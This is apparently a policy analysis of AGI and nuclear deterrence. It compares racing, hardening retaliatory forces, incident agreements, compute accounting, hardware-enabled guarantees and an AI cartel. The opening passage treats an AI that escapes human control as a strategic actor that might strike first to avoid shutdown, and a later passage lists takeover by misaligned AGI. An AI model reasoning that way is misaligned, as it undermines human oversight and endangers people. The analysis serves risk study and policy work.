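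A threat also works only if it comes with a promise not to carry it out against an adversary that complies. Humans would have trouble making that promise to an AI that escapes their control, because if they are likely to shut it down as soon as they can, it gains nothing by restraint. Rendall and colleagues describe this as a security dilemma, in which each side might want to strike first even though both would prefer to cooperate. The situation resembles Schelling's example of the householder and the burglar, except that humans and the AI may not understand each other's goals.

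Preventing the AI from succeeding looks more promising than threatening to punish it. Two governments could authenticate their crisis messages, agree to check with each other before responding to an anonymous attack, and make it harder to rent large amounts of computing power without identification. These measures work whether the culprit is an AI, a terrorist group or a third country. Governments could still deter people who help the AI.

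Most analysis of AI and nuclear deterrence leaves out AI as an independent actor. Winter-Levy and Lalwani, Pimpale and Stefanick examine what one state could do to another. Horowitz sets AGI aside, Payne's game has two players, and Jensen and colleagues assign every decision to a state. Tan, and Hendrycks and colleagues, count loss of control among the dangers of a race, but they mainly treat AI as something that goes wrong, without a strategy of its own. RAND's five hard problems explicitly include AI as an actor, and Rendall and colleagues call any analysis that ignores it "drastically incomplete".

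That is fair criticism of anyone who concludes that AI poses little nuclear danger because no state could carry out a disarming strike. It doesn't refute the narrower claim that such a strike would fail. Confidence that it would fail even helps prevent catalytic war, because a government that is sure its submarines will survive can take a day to find out who really attacked it.

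## Which policies follow from which assumptions?

Protecting retaliatory forces seems like an obvious policy. Other recommendations differ sharply because each depends on a guess about AGI, and some would have far worse consequences than others if the guess behind them were wrong.

### Harden the deterrent and stay calm

In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Fearon suggests that a government can do little about a rival's improving first-strike prospects "except work to make second-strike capabilities more robust". This means hiding and dispersing weapons, but also having redundant communications and secure control systems, which Fearon would prioritize even with current technology. Fearon opposes costly or dangerous measures taken out of fear that China will reach AGI first.

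Hardening makes sense even if Fearon is wrong about AGI, because a state whose forces were becoming vulnerable would need these measures. Staying calm is riskier, because if a rival could go from an AI breakthrough to working weapons within a year, a government that waited for clear evidence might have no time to respond. A government could reduce this risk cheaply by stockpiling decoys and road covers and deciding in advance which warning signs would justify using them.

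### Don't race

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, define racing as developing AI mainly in order to reach AGI before anyone else. A racing state avoids rules that might slow its own companies and tries to slow its competitors. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum find four assumptions behind this policy:

1. AGI is feasible soon.
2. Whoever alone controls AGI gains a decisive strategic advantage.
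3. A country's security and prosperity depend on who gains that advantage.
4. Another state is racing, or is likely to.

If all four are true, states seem to face a prisoner's dilemma. In the paper's illustrative matrix, each state gets a payoff of 3 if neither races and 2 if both do. A state that races alone gets 4 and its rival gets 0, so racing is better whatever the rival does.

But racing also creates dangers. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list five that could each kill at least 100 million people or do comparable harm: takeover by a misaligned AGI, misuse of an obedient one, preventive war, a cascade of smaller disruptions, and a gradual transfer of power to machines. They argue that the dangers rest on different assumptions, so someone who dismisses one still has to worry about the others. If each had a 3 per cent chance and they were independent, the chance of at least one would be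 14 per cent. But the dangers aren't fully independent, since the misuse scenario depends on AGI bringing a decisive advantage and preventive war depends on leaders believing that it will.

As an invented example of how such dangers change the game, suppose the expected damage to each state is 2 if only one races and 3 if both do.

- If the rival holds back, holding back brings 3 and racing brings 4 − 2 = 2.
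- If the rival races, holding back brings 0 − 2 = −2 and racing brings 2 − 3 = −1.

A state should then hold back if it thinks its rival is more likely than not to do the same. If a race by both subtracts 5 from the payoff instead of 3, a state that races against a racer gets −3, and holding back is better whatever the rival does. The choice therefore depends crucially on how much extra danger a second racer adds, and nobody has a good estimate of that.

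Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that racing may be warranted against an opponent that is certain to race, but they consider that certainty implausible and point out that a state's own behaviour affects what its rival does. Rendall and colleagues likewise argue that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. They want the United States to work on AI safety, alone and with others, and to avoid provoking a race that it might lose.

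If they are wrong about China, the United States could fall behind. It would mostly lose influence and wealth if deterrence survives, but it could end up with the zero in the matrix if deterrence fails. Restraint is still the safer mistake as long as takeoff is slow enough for the government to notice China speeding up and then catch up. The government can abandon restraint, but it may be unable to end a race it has provoked.

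Supporters of racing also argue that safety research depends on the most advanced models, both as objects of study and as research assistants, so slower AI progress would delay safety too. This is a good argument against stopping altogether, but a much weaker one for racing, because companies in a race have less time to act on what safety researchers find.

### Prepare for whatever comes

In nuclear planning, to ride out an attack means to absorb it before retaliating. Frelinger and Mueller apply this idea to the transition to AGI. Under their "AGI Rideout" strategy, the United States would make its AI industry resilient and develop ways to counter an adversary's fast-changing AI-enabled weapons, rather than try to win the race or slow it down. The strategy aims to avoid disaster whatever course AGI takes and to keep future leaders' options open. Jackson (2026) similarly argues in *Winning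 the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* that resilience and risk management belong at the core of a competitive AI strategy.

The strategy is less neutral about AGI than it sounds, because it works only if no state gains a lead too large for its rivals to recover from. Countermeasures to today's AI weapons would be of little use against technology decades ahead of them. Resilience measures also take time. If security work and duplicate data centres delayed American companies by two months, a seven-month lead would shrink to five. That delay matters little if leads bring modest benefits, but a great deal if the first state to reach AGI wins everything.

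In a chapter of the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Mueller warns that private AI companies may resist measures that make them less efficient. Mueller recommends serious "red teaming", in which people plan attacks as an enemy would, because the most important weak points may not be the obvious ones.

### Agree on incidents and human control

Confidence-building measures aim to prevent misunderstandings without limiting anyone's arsenal. In *AI and International Stability* (2021), Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre proposed an agreement on incidents involving autonomous military systems, modelled on the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement. The 1972 agreement required American and Soviet crews to keep a safe distance, signal their intentions and avoid simulating attacks on each other's ships. The two navies also met every year to discuss incidents. Horowitz and Scharre also suggested a norm of strict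 human control over nuclear launches, which most nuclear-armed states have since endorsed in some form.

Perry World House announced a project in 2026 to find further measures on AI and nuclear weapons. It argues that militaries absorb AI slowly enough that new agreements wouldn't become obsolete within months, and that this pace matters more than the speed of AI progress. Commercial AI's testing practices and standards are also partly public, so negotiators can refer to them more easily than to a classified programme. The obstacles include governments' wish to stay flexible while a technology is young, and the need for proposals that Beijing would accept.

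The assumption that armed forces will absorb AI slowly is plausible for nuclear command, where officers are cautious. It is weaker for conventional targeting, as the Pentagon's use of AI in the war with Iran suggests. An agreement about AI inside the armed forces would also not limit the use of AI in a laboratory to design better sonar. If takeoff is fast, these measures will probably achieve little, but they require so little that this is a poor reason to skip them. The main danger is that they would make governments feel safer than they are.

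### Why missiles are easier to count

Under New START, the United States and Russia declared their forces, and inspectors checked samples of them in up to 18 visits a year, while satellites monitored the silos. A missile is in one place at a time and nobody can copy it overnight, but AI has no comparable unit to count. Rendall and colleagues note that AI "escapes easy counting" and that assessments of its capabilities are frequently wrong.

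The political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, also in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control because its military and civilian uses look alike and it is deeply embedded in both the economy and the armed forces. Inspectors at a nuclear power station learn very little about a country's conventional forces. But to find out what an AI model was for, inspectors would probably need to see its algorithms, training data and how people used it, which could expose military and commercial secrets. If the model was used to hunt submarines, the other navy might also learn from the inspection how to evade detection.

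Brundage, in the same volume, proposes that inspectors track computing power instead, because a chip can do only so many operations a second and a few companies make the best ones. Operators could show what they had used most of their computing power for, leaving only a small share of unexplained "dark compute".

For example, 100,000 chips that each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second can do almost 9 × 10²⁴ a day. If inspectors could account for 95 per cent of this, the operator could still hide about 4 × 10²³ operations a day. Matching the 2 × 10²⁵ operations that outside estimates give for training GPT-4, a 2023 model, would then take about 46 days. Compute accounting could therefore make it hard to train a leading model in secret, but smaller models could still be trained that way. Better algorithms would also make the hidden share more useful every year.

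Brundage suggests making access to advanced chips conditional on inspections, with tariffs, remote deactivation and, in extreme cases, the threat of force against states that break the rules. This assumes that the enforcing states control the supply of chips. If China could make enough good chips of its own, it would lose much less by refusing inspections.

### An AI cartel

Vaynman and Volpe conclude that governments should make military uses of AI easier to recognise rather than keep trying to limit AI itself. They propose a cartel of leading states and companies that would require military AI to carry cryptographic watermarks, run on distinctive hardware or explain its decisions in a form that people can audit. Members would share advanced military AI only with countries that followed the same rules.

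Rockets are a precedent for making military and civilian uses of a technology distinguishable. In the 1960s the superpowers deployed long-range missiles and space launchers in similar ways. By the 1970s they had put missiles in hardened silos, while space agencies kept launching from above ground, so outsiders could tell the two apart. Companies might join a cartel for commercial reasons, as when the American chemical industry took part in the Chemical Weapons Convention because exclusion from regulated markets could have cost it $600 million a year.

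The rocket comparison shows a weakness in the plan. Armed forces had their own reasons to put missiles in silos, but they have no such reason to label their software. A missing watermark would not prove that a system is civilian, because a state that wanted to cheat would omit the watermark from its military systems. Vaynman and Volpe themselves also expect AI to let armed forces convert some civilian systems within hours. Inspectors would therefore still have to examine civilian AI.

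Vaynman and Volpe set out in a footnote the conditions the cartel needs:

- Being first to AGI must not let a state eliminate its adversaries.
- Disguising military technology as civilian must not bring large or lasting advantages.
- Compliance must not reveal company secrets that would weaken a member's strategic position.

The first condition is close to Fearon's conclusion about nuclear powers. If Pimpale is right that a large AI lead could make a disarming strike possible, the leader would have a strong reason to cheat, and the cartel would probably collapse.

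### Promises built into chips

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Part III* of a study on flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, propose adding a processor to AI chips, inside a tamper-resistant enclosure. The processor could prove what a chip had done and restrict what it would do in future. They consider uses that include guarantees about sovereignty and the balance of power. In principle, a state could use such chips to promise that its AI would not help to disarm a rival. Because the promise would be hard to break later, this would address the commitment problem that makes preventive war tempting.

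Rivals would first have to trust the hardware. Aarne and Petrie suggest that two blocs could each supply a processor for every device, which would lock itself if the two disagreed. Inspectors would also take finished devices at random and examine them in detail. If they examined one in every 1,000, their chance of picking at least one compromised device would depend on how many there were:

| Compromised devices | Chance that the sample includes at least one |
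|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 100 | 10% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 5,000 | 99% |

This should work quite well against anyone who needs thousands of compromised chips to train a powerful model in secret. It is a poor defence against theft, because a spy might need only one compromised device to copy a model out of the system. Aarne and Petrie would therefore add chip tracking, and they expect intelligence agencies to look for violations.

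A further difficulty for nuclear deterrence is that a program for finding submarines in sonar data may closely resemble one for tracking whales, and the chip would have to tell them apart. The program might also be small enough to run on unregistered chips. Aarne and Petrie accept that small amounts of computing power would escape the system, because they consider the most powerful models the main danger. That priority is sensible if the threat is superintelligence, but it could leave a narrow submarine detector unrestricted.

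### Why would the leader agree?

Limits on AI mostly constrain the leading country and help the others. If a lead in AI could end a rival's ability to retaliate, the leading country has the most to gain by refusing limits, and the rival has the most to fear from cheating. If a lead brings little military advantage, governments may find it easier to agree on limits, but those limits also do less to protect them.

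The leader has better reasons to agree if it expects its advantage to be brief or if the danger also threatens it. The United States accepted limits on missile defence in 1972 partly because the Soviet Union could have responded to any defence by building more missiles. Loss of control over AI and AI-designed pathogens would threaten the leader too. Fearon sees a possible common interest in limiting the spread of such biological and chemical capabilities, similar to the interest that led the superpowers to cooperate against nuclear proliferation.

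AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* goes much further. In its recommended scenario, governments delay superintelligence until 2040, make all AI research public and let dozens of companies catch up with the leaders. They also enter a regime of "mutually assured compute destruction", in which each side could destroy the other's computing power. The plan assumes that the current race would end in extinction or an irreversible concentration of power. Delay would do little harm compared with either outcome, but if the forecast is wrong, the world would wait years longer for medical and economic benefits, and governments would have needlessly made their computing power easy to attack.

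### What several camps can accept

People who disagree about AGI may still agree on what to preserve. *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates* (Predd, Baker and colleagues, 2026) identifies two conditions for enjoying AI's benefits. Humans must keep meaningful agency as they live alongside AI, and the world needs a security architecture stable enough to make that possible. Each condition depends on the other. Yuan (2026), in a Fudan University summary for Chinese readers with the same title, highlights the report's claim that Washington and Beijing both want to avoid losing the ability to decide their own course.

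Little about policy follows from that shared interest alone, because a government might race to protect its self-determination. But the interest does suggest testing a policy by whether it leaves both countries able to change course later. A preventive attack fails this test, but a secure second-strike capability passes because a country that can still retaliate can wait and reconsider.

Officials have also begun to look for steps that they wouldn't regret under any forecast. FAS (2026), the Federation of American Scientists, describes a January meeting at which two members of Congress and outside experts discussed "no-regrets" actions on AGI. For nuclear deterrence, a rough comparison might look like this:

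| Measure | If no AI can disarm a nuclear state | If a large AI lead could | If AI may escape control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoys, varied patrols and backup communications | Modest benefit | Essential | Give leaders time to identify an attacker |
| Mock attacks on one's own forces, using the best available AI | Confirm that the deterrent works | Find weak points early | Find ways an AI could interfere |
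| Authenticated crisis hotlines | Useful | Useful | Expose forged messages |
| Launch on warning | Adds danger for little benefit | Protects silos but makes accidents likelier | Makes a faked attack more dangerous |
| Racing to AGI | Little military benefit | Tempting | Very dangerous |
| Publishing AI research | Little effect on deterrence | Helps rivals catch up | Helps safety researchers, but also spreads dangerous AI |

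The measures in the first three rows make sense under nearly every assumption. None of them requires a government to predict when AGI will arrive, and most don't need a rival's consent. Hotlines do, but that agreement is fairly easy to reach. Better ways to identify the source of a cyberattack, which Mueller calls "unequivocally desirable", also make sense under nearly every assumption.

### Where good measures conflict

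The clearest conflict is between raising alert levels and preventing accidents. Suppose launch on warning eliminated a 1-in-10,000 yearly chance of a surprise attack but added a 1-in-5,000 yearly chance of a mistaken launch. It would double the yearly risk of nuclear war. A frightened government might adopt it anyway, because a surprise attack is easier to picture than a mistaken launch.

Almost everyone wants AI companies to guard their models better, since criminals and terrorists could misuse a stolen one. But if Pimpale is right that leaks keep the leading laboratories close in capability, better security could widen the gap between states, and a wide gap makes a disarming strike conceivable. Publishing research would help a lagging nuclear power catch up, but it might also help an amateur make a pathogen. A government has to decide which danger is worse, and Fearon, who doubts that AGI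 can disarm a nuclear state, has good reason to worry more about the amateur.

Missile interceptors that protect silos and command posts make retaliation more certain, which is also the purpose of hardening. But Russia and China may see the same interceptors as the start of a wider defence that would stop their own retaliation. The United States could reduce this fear by keeping the interceptors few and close to the sites they protect, but this would leave its cities exposed.
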